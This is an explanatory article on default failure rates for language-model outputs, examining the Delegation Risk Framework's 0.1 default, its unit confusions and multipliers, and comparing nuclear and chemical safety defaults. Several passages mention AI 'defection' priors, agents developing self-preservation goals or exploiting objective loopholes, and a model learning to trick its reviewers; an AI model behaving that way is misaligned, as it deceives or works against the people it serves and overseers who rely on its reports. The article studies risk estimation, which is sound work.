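# Default failure probabilities for language-model outputs: how they are chosen and why they are hard to validate

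## What a default failure probability is and what it is used for

A default failure probability is a failure rate that a planner assigns to a kind of component before anyone has a record of how the particular component performs. People who build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these numbers at the design stage, when the product has no users and there are no failures to count. Safety engineers relied on similar numbers long before language models existed.

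A clear case is the Delegation Risk Framework, a set of web pages about the risks of handing tasks to AI systems and other agents. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute wrote it with substantial help from Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *FAQ & Common Objections*, Gooen answers the question of how to estimate failure probabilities with a table of four rows:

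- historical data, for a planner who has logs of similar systems
- red-team results, which come from deliberately attacking the system and measuring how often it fails
- expert judgment, for novel systems
- conservative defaults, which are 0.1 for the outputs of a language model and 0.01 for code

A planner with no logs, test results or expert to call has to use the last row. Gooen adds that the specific number matters less than using one method for all components, updating as data come in, and erring toward overestimating risk.

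Gooen wrote the pages over a few days, and the Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site* describes its formulas and numbers as "illustrative, not validated", so it would be unfair to treat 0.1 as a research finding. The pages are still worth examining closely because they show every step from a guessed probability to a decision that a system is safe enough to launch.

### Failures and units of exposure

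A rate of 0.1 means nothing until the planner has settled what counts as a failure and what the failures are a fraction of.

The standard definition of a failure in computing, from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. For a language model, a failure is an output that breaks a stated requirement. Suppose a shop requires every statement its support bot makes about refunds to agree with its published policy, which allows refunds for 30 days. A reply that promises a refund after 60 days is a failure, but a clumsy reply with the right number of days is not. If the shop also requires replies to be polite, the bot's failure rate rises even though its replies are the same.

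Avižienis and colleagues also count a case as a failure if the specification itself was inadequate. A bot that quotes the refund policy correctly but reveals another customer's address in the same reply has met the shop's requirement. The reply is still a failure by their definition, because the requirement left out privacy. If the shop computes its failure rate from the written requirement, it will not count that reply.

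A failure rate is the long-run number of failures per unit of exposure, which can be an output, a task, a conversation or a month. A bot that gives 30 wrong replies in 1,000 has an observed rate of 0.03 per reply. Changing the unit can change the rate substantially. If a bot gets one reply in ten wrong and its errors are independent, about 65% of its ten-reply conversations contain at least one wrong reply (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

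Measured error rates also depend on whether the unit is a claim or a response. In August 2025 OpenAI published error rates for several of its models on real ChatGPT traffic. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of the older model o3's individual claims were wrong, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. Either number could reasonably be called "the error rate of o3", although one is nearly double the other. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the two figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. o3's error rate was therefore a bit under three times that of gpt-5-thinking per claim, and more than four times per response. The response figures also use a narrower definition of failure, because they ignore minor errors.

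### Priors and the beta distribution

Nobody knows the true failure rate before deployment, and a single number such as 0.1 doesn't show how unsure the planner is. The planner can express that uncertainty with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate that the planner holds before seeing the data. For instance, a planner might think that the bot's rate is probably under 10%, has a small chance of exceeding 30%, and is almost certainly above zero.

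The usual mathematical form for such a belief is the beta distribution, a family of distributions over rates between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, specify one member, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). It is easy to update, since Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + f, b + s) after f failures and s successes. The two starting numbers therefore act like counts of failures and successes that the planner has already seen, and the larger their sum, the more real data it takes to move the estimate.

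The Delegation Risk Framework contains two priors for a general-purpose language model, and their means are nearly equal. Its *Trust Updater* starts from a reliability of 90%, which corresponds to a failure prior of Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%. Its *Probability Priors* gives Beta(8, 80) for ordinary errors, with a mean of 9.1%, and Gooen ties this prior to error rates on benchmarks. If the model then fails on 3 of 53 tasks, an observed rate of 5.7%, the first prior becomes Beta(4, 59) and its mean drops to 6.3%. The second becomes Beta(11, 130) and its mean drops only to 7.8%.

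| Prior for the failure rate | a + b | Mean before | Mean after 3 failures in 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10 | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| Beta(8, 80) | 88 | 9.1% | 7.8% |

Two planners can both write "about 0.1" in a spreadsheet and disagree sharply about how far a good first month should reassure them.

### Numbers that resemble a default

A measured failure rate comes from counting errors. OpenAI's 4.8% is the rate of major errors, under a particular definition, for one model on one company's traffic. A planner who copies that figure into the design of a legal research assistant is using it as a default, because the evidence for it comes from a different system and nobody has observed the assistant doing legal research.

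A safety target is a decision about how much failure people will accept. Avižienis and colleagues write that a system's specification must include the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for a given environment of use. For nuclear power, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Glossary* puts the typical target for damage to a reactor core at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Setting a low target does not lower the actual failure rate, so a reactor can miss its target, and a language model can fail far more often than its owner finds acceptable.

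A model's stated confidence is the third quantity that can be mistaken for a default failure probability. Many models will, on request, rate their confidence in an answer from 0 to 100, but subtracting that number from 100 may not give the actual failure rate. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested several leading models on 34 questions about charts, each in three variants. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 97.1% correctly with an average stated confidence of 97.9, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84.3% correctly with an average of 97.8. Subtraction would give both models a failure rate of about 2%, but the observed rates were 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

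That quiz was small and covered only one kind of task, but a broader test gave a similar result. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, across 15 models and 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its confidence accordingly. Stated confidence may well become useful once someone has compared it with a record of right and wrong answers, but the planner does not have that record before deployment.

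### From a probability to a budget

A default earns its place in a plan through an expected-loss calculation. The planner lists the failure modes, meaning the particular ways in which the system can fail, multiplies the probability of each by the damage it would do, and adds up the results:

expected loss = Σ P(failure mode) × damage(failure mode)

Suppose the shop's support bot has a single failure mode and sends 1,000 replies a month, and each wrong reply costs the shop $20 in staff time and refunds. At the default failure rate of 0.1, the shop should expect 100 wrong replies and a loss of $2,000 a month. The expected loss is $200 at a rate of 0.01 and $6,000 at 0.3. If the shop will accept a loss of up to $500 a month, the same bot passes at 0.01 and fails at the other two rates. The highest acceptable rate is 0.025, or 25 wrong replies in 1,000.

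Leaving out the number of replies is an easy mistake that can make the total expected damage badly wrong. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Delegation Risk Calculator* includes an example of a customer support bot with four failure modes. A wrong answer has a probability of 0.05 and does $500 of damage, so it contributes $25 to the total. A leak of customer data contributes $50 (0.001 times $50,000), harmful content contributes $100 (0.01 times $10,000), and a crash or endless loop contributes $20 (0.02 times $1,000).

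Gooen adds these up to $195 a month and judges the bot well within a budget of $500. But the example does not specify the unit for these probabilities. If 0.05 is the chance of a wrong answer in a whole month, the bot gives about one wrong answer every 20 months, which would make it unusually reliable. If 0.05 is the chance per reply, and the bot sends 1,000 replies a month, then wrong answers alone cost $25,000 a month and the four failure modes together cost $195,000. The only unit on Gooen's page of priors is the invocation, a single call to a component, while the framework's budgets are all monthly, so comparing the two requires a figure for monthly volume.

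Planners accept these difficulties because they must make decisions before launch. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Introduction*, Gooen argues that a number lets people compare systems, follow changes over time and make principled trade-offs, but concedes that the result is only as good as the estimates that go into it. In the framework's *Quick Start*, the planner sets a monthly budget (Gooen suggests $500 to $2,000 for an internal tool whose mistakes people can undo), fills in a probability and a damage for each failure mode, and compares the total with the budget. If the total is too high, the planner adds checks or removes permissions, starting with the component that contributes most, and then estimates again. For a bot that answers employees' questions from internal documents, Gooen assumes a 0.1 probability of making things up, arrives at $156 a month against a budget of $1,000,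 and concludes that the bot needs no redundancy.

A longer example in the Delegation Risk Framework uses expected losses to decide where to add a check. A research assistant has three parts: a paper summarizer with an expected loss of $150, a code deployer with $1,100, and a coordinator with $520. The total of $1,770 fits a monthly budget of $2,000, but the code deployer takes up more than half of that budget, so Gooen adds a program that verifies deployments and catches 99% of the malicious ones. Gooen then reports a new total of $671, which looks wrong because $1,000 of the deployer's $1,100 comes from ordinary buggy code and only $100 from malicious code, and the example doesn't say that the verifier catches ordinary bugs. If the loss from those bugs stays the same, the new total is $1,671.

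The $1,000 for buggy code assumes a probability of 0.05 and damage of $20,000. With the framework's default for language-model outputs, 0.1, that line would be $2,000 and the total for the original system would be $2,770, well over budget. With the default for code, 0.01, the total would be $970. It is unclear from the FAQ's two categories which default applies to code that a language model wrote.

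Gooen's advice that the specific number matters less than a consistent method is sound for ranking. If a planner triples every probability in a plan, the order of the components by expected loss stays the same, and so does the best place for the first check. Budgeting does depend on the specific number, because the planner has to compare what a check saves with its price. Suppose the shop can pay $300 a month for a review step that catches half of the bot's wrong replies. At a failure rate of 0.1, the step saves $1,000, which is more than it costs, but at 0.01 it saves only $100. Consistency also doesn't help a planner choose between two language models. If both get the default of 0.1, their probabilities are the same even if one model fails more often.

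A prior is better than a single number, and Gooen recommends using one. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Estimates Registry* warns that point estimates understate uncertainty and can lead to poor decisions near critical thresholds. The framework's *Risk Calculator* therefore draws 10,000 scenarios from distributions for probability and damage. In its sample output, the expected loss is $222 a month, but the loss exceeds $557 in 5% of scenarios.

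The shop can do the same with its bot. Under Beta(1, 9), the failure rate has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.6% and 28%, which gives an expected monthly loss of roughly $110 to $5,700. The chance that the true rate is below the 2.5% the budget allows is about one in five under this prior, but well below 1% under Beta(8, 80). Both priors come from the same framework and describe the same kind of component, and their means differ by less than one percentage point. Yet a shop owner would conclude from the first that the bot is possibly affordable and from the second that it almost certainly isn't. A distribution therefore needs a justification for its width as well as its mean. Whether a plan uses a distribution or a single number such as 0.1, the justification has to apply to the particular system and definition of failure.

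## How the default numbers for language models were chosen

Gooen's Delegation Risk Framework has the most detailed published defaults for language models, with a prior, a reason and a level of confidence for each kind of component. Gooen sorts components into four classes: ordinary code, narrow models trained for one task, general language models, and agents, which plan and act on their own. Each class has one prior for accidents, which are failures caused by a bug, a misunderstanding or a lack of ability, and another for defection, which is intentional misbehavior in pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the person the system works for.

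| Component | Accidents | Defection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Beta(1, 10000), mean 0.01% | 0 | 0.01% |
| Narrow model | Beta(5, 200), mean 2.4% | Beta(1, 1000), mean 0.1% | 2.6% |
| General language model | Beta(8, 80), mean 9.1% | Beta(2, 200), mean 1.0% | 10% |
| Agent | Beta(15, 60), mean 20% | Beta(8, 50), mean 13.8% | 34% |

The 9.1% for a general language model rests mainly on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Gooen writes that benchmarks show error rates of 5 to 20% on reasoning tasks, that language models make plausible-sounding errors people may not catch, and that the rate of invented content varies widely by domain. Gooen doesn't name the benchmarks, and the page's references are a public database of AI incidents and the general research output of three organizations, so readers can't tell which models or questions produced the 5 to 20%.

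The evidence for the 1% chance of defection is weaker. Gooen argues that language models show some awareness of their situation and can reason about goals, and that cases such as Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, suggest a potential for misbehavior. These reasons don't imply 1% in particular, and Gooen labels the number a "placeholder pending research".

Gooen argues that agents compound errors from step to step, may find loopholes in the objective they were trained on, and may develop goals such as self-preservation. The 13.8% for defection has the confidence label "speculative", which the Delegation Risk Framework defines as "not yet suitable for decisions". It makes up about two-fifths of the 34% total, so a planner who budgets with that total is relying partly on a placeholder.

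### From a benchmark to 0.1

Gooen's pages imply a procedure for arriving at 0.1, though Gooen doesn't set it out. The planner assigns the component to a class, takes an error rate from benchmarks, rounds it to a power of ten and favors a higher estimate over a lower one.

Sorting systems by class lets an analyst assign a failure rate to a system with no record, much as nuclear engineers assign a nominal error rate to each type of human task. This works well if members of a class fail at similar rates. But Gooen's class of general language models includes GPT-4, Claude and every open-source model, and in OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT traffic, even two models from the same company differ more than fourfold in errors per response.

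The benchmark range is also wider than the prior that Gooen bases on it. Beta(8, 80) puts 90% of its probability between about 4.5% and 15% and only about 0.2% above 20%, an error rate that Gooen says benchmarks have shown. The prior for narrow models is stranger, because Gooen cites error rates of 2 to 10% on test data and higher ones in real use, then chooses a mean of 2.4%.

A benchmark error also differs from the event whose cost a planner wants to estimate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) splits expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. Gooen's formula omits the second of these, so a planner who enters a benchmark error rate must use the average damage over all wrong answers, including the many that do no harm. Gooen's example of a research assistant in the Delegation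 Risk Framework sets the probability of misrepresenting a paper's findings at 0.02, a fifth of the default, and the damage from sending research in the wrong direction at $5,000. The lower probability makes sense if it covers only serious mistakes, but Gooen doesn't explain it.

The rounding is easiest to see in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Quick Start*, which gives planners four guide probabilities: 0.1 for a failure that happens regularly without safeguards, 0.01 for an occasional one that shows up in testing, 0.001 for a rare but plausible one, and 0.0001 for one that requires an adversary. If a planner rounds to the nearest power of ten, every rate from about 3% to 32% becomes 10%. For the shop's support bot, that range covers losses from about $630 to $6,300 a month.

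The FAQ's two defaults also appear in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Cross-Domain Benchmarks*, which compares AI with industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One table there lists a failure rate of 1 in 100 operations for general software and 1 in 10 for AI, without citing a source for either. Elsewhere on the page, Gooen describes AI as about as reliable as general software, with a failure rate of about 1 in 100.

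The default of 0.1 doesn't seem very conservative. Gooen advises planners to start with conservative estimates because, according to the Delegation Risk Framework, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. But 10% is the geometric midpoint of the 5 to 20% range, and it is less than one percentage point above the mean of the accident prior. A planner who used it for a system that fails 20% of the time would underestimate the failure rate by half.

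### Multipliers for complexity and domain

After choosing a prior, the planner multiplies it by two factors. The task factor ranges from 0.5 for simple tasks to 4 for very complex ones. The domain factor is 0.5 for internal tools, 1 for customer-facing products, 2 for finance, 3 for healthcare and 5 for safety-critical uses. The Delegation Risk Framework offers no evidence for these values. Its worked example is a code review agent with a moderately complex task and a customer-facing role, so both factors equal 1 and leave the prior unchanged.

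Larger factors can produce probabilities above 100%. For a very complex task in a safety-critical domain, the accident rate of a general language model becomes 9.1% × 4 × 5 = 182%. For a very complex healthcare task, it is 109%. Agents start from 20%, so their rate reaches 100% for a moderately complex safety-critical task and exceeds 100% for five of the twenty possible combinations of factors.

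Multiplying the odds of failure would avoid this problem, although the 4 and the 5 would still be guesses. The odds are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, so a 9.1% chance of failure corresponds to odds of 1 to 10. Multiplying those odds by 20 gives 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

The domain factor may also count the same harm twice. A wrong dose does more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz, but the hospital setting doesn't make the model more likely to get the dose wrong, and the expected-loss formula already includes the extra harm in its damage term. A higher probability would be justified if a domain had harder questions or stricter requirements. A hospital might, for instance, count a missing warning as a failure where a shop would not. The planner should then work out the factor from those questions and requirements, since there is no reason to expect it to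 be 3 in every hospital.

### The same prior per call and per month

The unit of exposure matters more than any of the multipliers. Gooen's page of priors counts failures per call. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Calculator* recommends the same Beta(8, 80) for general language models, but uses it for the probability that a type of failure occurs in a given month.

Gooen gives three different failure rates for code. The page of priors puts the rate at 0.01% of calls, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Trust Calibration* at about 1% of tasks, and the *Risk Calculator* at about 1% of months. The table below converts the per-call and per-month rates to a common basis for a component that handles 1,000 calls a month, using the mean of each prior and assuming that failures are independent.

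| Default | Failure rate per call | Chance of at least one failure in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 9.1% per call | 9.1% | nearly 100% |
| Language model, 9.1% per month | 0.0095% | 9.1% |
| Code, 0.01% per call | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Code, 1% per month | 0.001% | 1% |

Reading the language model's prior as a monthly rate implies that the model is about 950 times as reliable per call, which matches the page of priors' figure for well-tested code. For code, the calculator's 1% per month implies only about a tenth as many failures at this volume as 0.01% per call, even though the percentage is a hundred times as large.

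The effect on a budget is just as large. The *Risk Calculator* recommends a damage distribution for language models with a median of $1,000 and a mean of about $1,500. Under the monthly reading, the expected loss is about $136 a month. If the planner applies the same two distributions to each of 1,000 calls, the expected loss rises to about $136,000.

Gooen's rough figures on reported incidents don't match either reading. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Incident Database Integration* estimates 50 chatbot incidents over two years among 10,000 deployed systems, or 0.25% per system per year. Gooen suggests multiplying this by 5 to 20 to account for unreported incidents, which gives 1.25% to 5% per year. By comparison, a 9.1% chance per month amounts to 68% per year. Both figures could be right, since databases mostly collect public incidents and a bot can give many wrong answers without causing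 one, but a planner still has to decide which one a budget should cover. In the framework's *Expert Elicitation Guide*, Gooen advises that a question about failure should specify the outcome, the period and the unit, but "0.1 for LLM outputs" specifies at most the unit.

The pages also differ on how much better code is than a language model. According to the page of priors, a language model fails about 1,000 times as often as code, while the FAQ's defaults differ only by a factor of 10. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Implementation Decision Guide* multiplies risk by 0.3 for ordinary code and by 1 for a language model constrained by prompts and tests, a factor of about 3. If a language-model component has an expected loss of $1,000 a month, replacing it with code would reduce that loss by about $999 according to the page of priors, $900 according to the FAQ and $700 according to the guide.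 If the code costs $800 a month, the replacement is worthwhile under the first two estimates but not the third.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the weak basis for the code figure. Gooen supports the 0.01% with industry data of about 0.1 to 1 defects per thousand lines of code, but *Cross-Domain Benchmarks* lists 15 to 50 for typical commercial software. Neither defect rate converts directly into failures per call, because a defect causes a failure only when a call runs the faulty code.

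Estimates of the probability of defection vary by a factor of ten. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition*, accidents make up about 80% of the risk from a general language model, compared with 90% on the page of priors. If both kinds of failure do equal damage and the probability of an accident stays at 9.1%, an 80% share implies a defection probability of about 2.3%. But in the worked example on the same page, the two ways a summarizer could defect have a combined probability of 0.22%.

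### Gooen's defense of the numbers

Gooen calls the numbers in the roughly 100,000-word Delegation Risk Framework illustrative, and warns that the language model that helped write it may have invented some of them, along with some citations. The framework's *Experimental* section says the priors and calculators are "not yet validated against real-world deployments", although it also describes the priors as calibrated. Gooen presents the estimates as hypotheses and asks readers for incident data and corrections.

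Gooen defends the default of 0.1 in the Delegation Risk Framework by arguing that consistency and regular updates matter more than the exact value. This defense is strongest on updates. Suppose a shop starts from Beta(8, 80) for its support bot, checks 500 replies and finds 25 wrong (5%). Its estimated failure rate falls from 9.1% to 5.6%. If it had started from the much weaker Beta(1, 9), the estimate would now be 5.1%, so after 500 checks the choice of prior hardly matters.

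But how quickly data can outweigh a prior depends on what counts as one observation. Beta(8, 80) carries as much weight as 88 observations. If each reply counts as one, a bot that sends 1,000 replies a month produces that many in less than three days. The *Risk Calculator* counts each month as one observation, so the shop needs more than seven years of data to match the prior's weight.

Updates to the default numbers also come too late to inform the decision to launch. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *5-Minute Introduction*, a workplace bot that answers questions from company documents has an expected loss of $56 a month, $50 of it from the language model. The budget is $500, and Gooen concludes "Ship it." The example doesn't show the probability, damage or unit used to calculate the $50.

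A planner who takes the code default from one page and the language-model default from another is using inconsistent defaults. The framework is probably most useful to someone who sticks to one page, one unit and one definition of failure, and ignores the competing numbers.

### Other published defaults

Few other authors have published defaults for language models, and 0.1 is not an industry standard. One possible source is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a component can fail and score each from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and the chance that nobody detects it. In mature fields, an occurrence score can correspond to a specific frequency. For example, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses a radiotherapy scale on which a score of 1 means 0.01% and a score of 2 means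 0.02%.

Analyses of AI systems tend to be vaguer. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMEA to a model that learns to trick its human reviewers, and rates the occurrence as "Low but non-zero". *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of agent failures, but describes the ratings as the authors' illustrative judgments. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) use FMEA to sort failures that monitors have already detected, which is too late for a planner who needs a default. Engineers also use language models to draft FMEAs for other products, and *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists inconsistent scores as a limitation of that practice.

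Actual numbers are easier to find in work on agents, where researchers often assume an error rate per step to explain why long tasks fail. *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the AI company Lyzr (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), assumes that cheaper models get 5% of actions wrong and calculates that a majority vote among five of them would be wrong only 0.11% of the time. In a separate illustration, it assumes a 1% error rate per step, which it treats as exceptionally good, and finds that a 100-step task would succeed only 36.6% of the time.

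The result of the voting calculation depends heavily on the choice of 5%. At the FAQ's 10%, a vote among five models would be wrong about 0.86% of the time, more than seven times as often as at 5%. Patel and colleagues themselves cite two models that invented content at rates of 27% and 28% on long pieces of writing, although a long piece gives a model many more chances to go wrong than a single action does.

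Both calculations also assume that errors are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same 1% error rate per step to show that the chance of an error-free run falls below half at 69 steps. It treats this as "only a baseline" because agents can recover from errors and one error can affect the next. It cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) says that assuming independent errors at a constant rate is systematically wrong for long tasks.

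Researchers can sometimes measure the failure rate per step before a long run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested models on a random sample of steps from a puzzle about moving disks, and used the results to estimate the success rate and cost of the full task. This was possible because the puzzle has a known solution, which gives the correct answer to every step. A shop planning a support bot has no such answer key and doesn't yet know what its customers will ask.

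## Default error rates in nuclear and chemical safety

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors and chemical plants have relied on default failure rates for decades. Serious accidents happen too rarely for engineers to measure their frequency directly, so they estimate it by combining the failure rates of individual components, operators and software. Some of those rates come from operating records, but others began as rough judgments or rules about what an analyst may claim.

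### Operator error in nuclear plants

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a method for estimating how often nuclear plant operators will get a task wrong. Researchers at what is now Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and issued versions in 1995, 1999 and 2005. The analyst decides whether a task involves diagnosis, which covers all thinking and deciding, action, such as pressing a button, or both. The default error rate is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight factors, such as stress and the quality of the written procedures, and multiplies the default by a number for each rating. If a task involves both diagnosis and action, the analyst adds the two results, which gives 0.011 under ordinary conditions.

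The 2005 manual doesn't clearly explain where these numbers came from. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traced most of them to THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a 1983 handbook with tables of error rates for specific tasks. The 0.01 is THERP's median error rate for a control-room crew with 30 minutes to diagnose a problem. The 0.001 comes from a 1975 reactor safety study, which used it as the rate of operating a switch by mistake. THERP gives the same rate for misreading a digital indicator and for incorrectly following a step in a short written procedure.

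The SPAR-H multipliers linked to THERP rest partly on expert judgment. *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators* (Massaiu, 2014) notes that THERP divides work into small tasks and uses expert judgment where data were lacking. SPAR-H's developers then used their own judgment to match those tasks to general conditions. The table shows the origins of some of the multipliers in the 2005 version.

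| Condition | Multiplier | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough time | 10 | THERP's rates for diagnosis within 20 and 30 minutes |
| Extreme stress | 5 | THERP's multiplier for skilled operators |
| Missing or misleading instruments | 50 | THERP's rate for controls that work against people's expectations |
| Degraded fitness, such as fatigue | 5 | Slightly above the value in HEART, another method |
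| Little experience | 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action | Judgment; the nearest THERP entries are 2 |
| Procedures organized by symptom | 0.5 for diagnosis | Extrapolation from the penalties for poor procedures |

The matching left a lot of room for choice. In 1995, the developers compared one THERP entry, an error rate of 0.05, with the default for diagnosis to support a multiplier of 5 for poor procedures. In 2005, they compared the same entry with the default for action to support a multiplier of 50 for missing procedures.

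The developers knew that operators being unfit for duty had contributed to well-known accidents, but they had little evidence of how much it raised the error rate. In 1995 they chose a conservative multiplier of 25, which gave error rates of 0.25 for diagnosis and 0.025 for action. Since 1999, SPAR-H has instead assumed that an unfit operator always fails. According to Boring and Blackman, this change was for consistency, because the method already assumed that operators always fail when they have too little time.

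Multiplying several large factors can produce a probability above 1, as it did with Gooen's multipliers for language models. An operator who has to make a diagnosis under extreme stress with misleading instruments would get an error rate of 0.01 × 5 × 50 = 2.5. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, give the correction, where N is the default rate and F is the product of the multipliers:

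error rate = (N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

This formula multiplies the odds of an error by F, so the result can never exceed 1. In the example, it gives 0.72.

Read literally, the guidance applies the correction only when the simple product exceeds 1, which can make a worse situation look safer. For diagnosis, the multipliers for incomplete procedures (20), high stress (2) and moderate complexity (2) give an uncorrected error rate of 0.8. If the stress becomes extreme, the product rises to 2, but the correction reduces it to 0.67. Applying the correction every time avoids this problem.

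The correction doesn't show that the factors multiply. Boring and Blackman warn that they may not, and that they may overlap. Whaley and colleagues, for example, tell analysts who have already counted a shortage of time not to count it again as stress.

### Limits that became estimates

Many reactors rely on software to shut them down when something goes wrong. Analysts need the probability that this software fails when needed, and many have used 1 in 10,000 per demand. In *MODIG*, Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues (2016) reported that it was "difficult to find any basis for the numbers used" in nuclear risk studies. The only basis they found was a standard statement that analysts should not claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

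That statement limits what analysts may claim, presumably because testing can rarely demonstrate a lower failure rate. An analyst who believes that a program fails once in a million demands must still enter 1 in 10,000. But analysts began to use the same number as a screening value for software in general. A screening value is supposed to be high enough that a component can be ignored if it looks harmless at that rate. Using the limit this way assumes that no program fails more often than the lowest rate anyone may claim. If a badly designed program fails once in 100 demands, 1 in 10,000 understates its failure rate by a factor of 100. Civil aviation avoids this mistake by not assigning software a failure probability.

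Bäckström and colleagues propose separate estimates for crashes and wrong outputs. For crashes of application software, they use a record of 44 million processor-hours without a crash on one widely used platform, which gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million for a 24-hour emergency. Wrong outputs are harder to estimate because the system doesn't detect them automatically, observers may miss them, and there is too little operating experience. For these, they propose a default of one in a million, multiplied by a factor between 0.01 and 10,000 that depends on how complex the program is and how thoroughly its developers checked it. The results range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100. These numbers are still judgments, but they differ between good and bad software.

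Nuclear analysts also set minimum values for human error, because multiplying small probabilities can make operators look impossibly reliable. Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for a single task. They argue that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an analyst who calculates an error rate of one in a million has left out a cause of failure that is just as likely. This is a good reason to distrust very small estimates, but it doesn't establish how often operators make mistakes.

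Minimum probabilities for human error vary widely in practice. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, surveyed US utilities and received seven responses from six of them. According to EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), four responses reported no minimum for a single error, and the other three gave minimums from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. EPRI also reviewed the minimums in published methods and guidance and concluded that "none is grounded on objective evidence".

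NRC guidance from 2005 suggested one of these minimums, saying that the combined probability of all the human errors in an accident sequence should not fall below about 1 in 100,000. The guidance's writers told Whaley and colleagues that they mainly wanted analysts to check whether one error made another more likely, but many analysts treated the number as an absolute limit. EPRI reports that, as a result, some safety findings at plants moved from the lowest risk category to a higher one.

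### The 0.1 in chemical plants

Chemical engineers often use 0.1, the same number as the language-model default, in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails, and compares the result with a target.

*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) analyzes a tank that can burst if it overfills. The level controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. The relief valve fails on 0.01 of demands, and someone is nearby 10% of the time, so this cause leads to 0.0001 deaths a year. Operator error during startup adds 0.00002 deaths a year. The company's target is 0.000001 deaths a year, so it needs an extra automatic shutdown that fails on no more than 1 in 120 demands.

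The 0.1 appears in this analysis with three different units:

- An ordinary control system fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. Under the industry standard IEC 61511, a company that wants to claim a lower rate must build and test the controller as safety equipment.
- A control system that serves as a safeguard fails on 0.1 of demands. The same standard allows no more credit than that.
- An operator makes a mistake in 0.1 of attempts at a task, or fails to respond to 0.1 of alarms. British guidance accepts a generic human error rate only if it is at least 0.1 or the analyst has adapted it to local conditions.

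In each case, a company that uses 0.1 can skip work that a lower number would require. The default is reasonable for that purpose, but the rules don't imply that controllers or operators actually fail at that rate.

Beedle's experience suggests that controllers usually have fewer dangerous failures than the default of 0.1 a year. At that rate, a site with 200 control loops would have one about every two and a half weeks, which seems too often for a working plant. Over 20 years of leading and auditing these analyses, Beedle informally compared the default with plant staff's reports and with how often safety systems had to act, and found that 0.1 was generally at the high end. This is one consultant's experience, and Beedle notes that the rates vary widely between plants.

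The default can affect what a company buys. If the tank's controller failed 0.01 times a year, the extra shutdown would be allowed to fail on 1 in 30 demands, which would put it in a less strict safety class. But other assumptions matter more. Beedle calculates the risk of death with the strictest assumptions and then with more realistic ones, and the second result is 4,000 times lower. Reducing the default rates for the controller and the operator accounts for a factor of 10. The other factor of 400 comes from decisions such as whether two controllers in the same system count as independent, and whether the calculation includes the chance that nobody is nearby.

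### Checking the estimates in a simulator

The main attempt to check predictions of operator error took place in a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes how 14 crews of licensed operators each handled four simulated emergencies. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods, including SPAR-H, to predict how often the crews would fail at 13 defined points. The analysts predicted without seeing the results for those emergencies, and the staff who scored the crews didn't know the predictions.

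The four emergencies were easier and harder versions of two accidents: a leaking tube in a steam generator, and a loss of the water that the steam generators use to cool the reactor. The failure counts come from *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016).

| Task | Failures, easier version | Failures, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
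| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the safety injection of water | 0 of 14 | not included |
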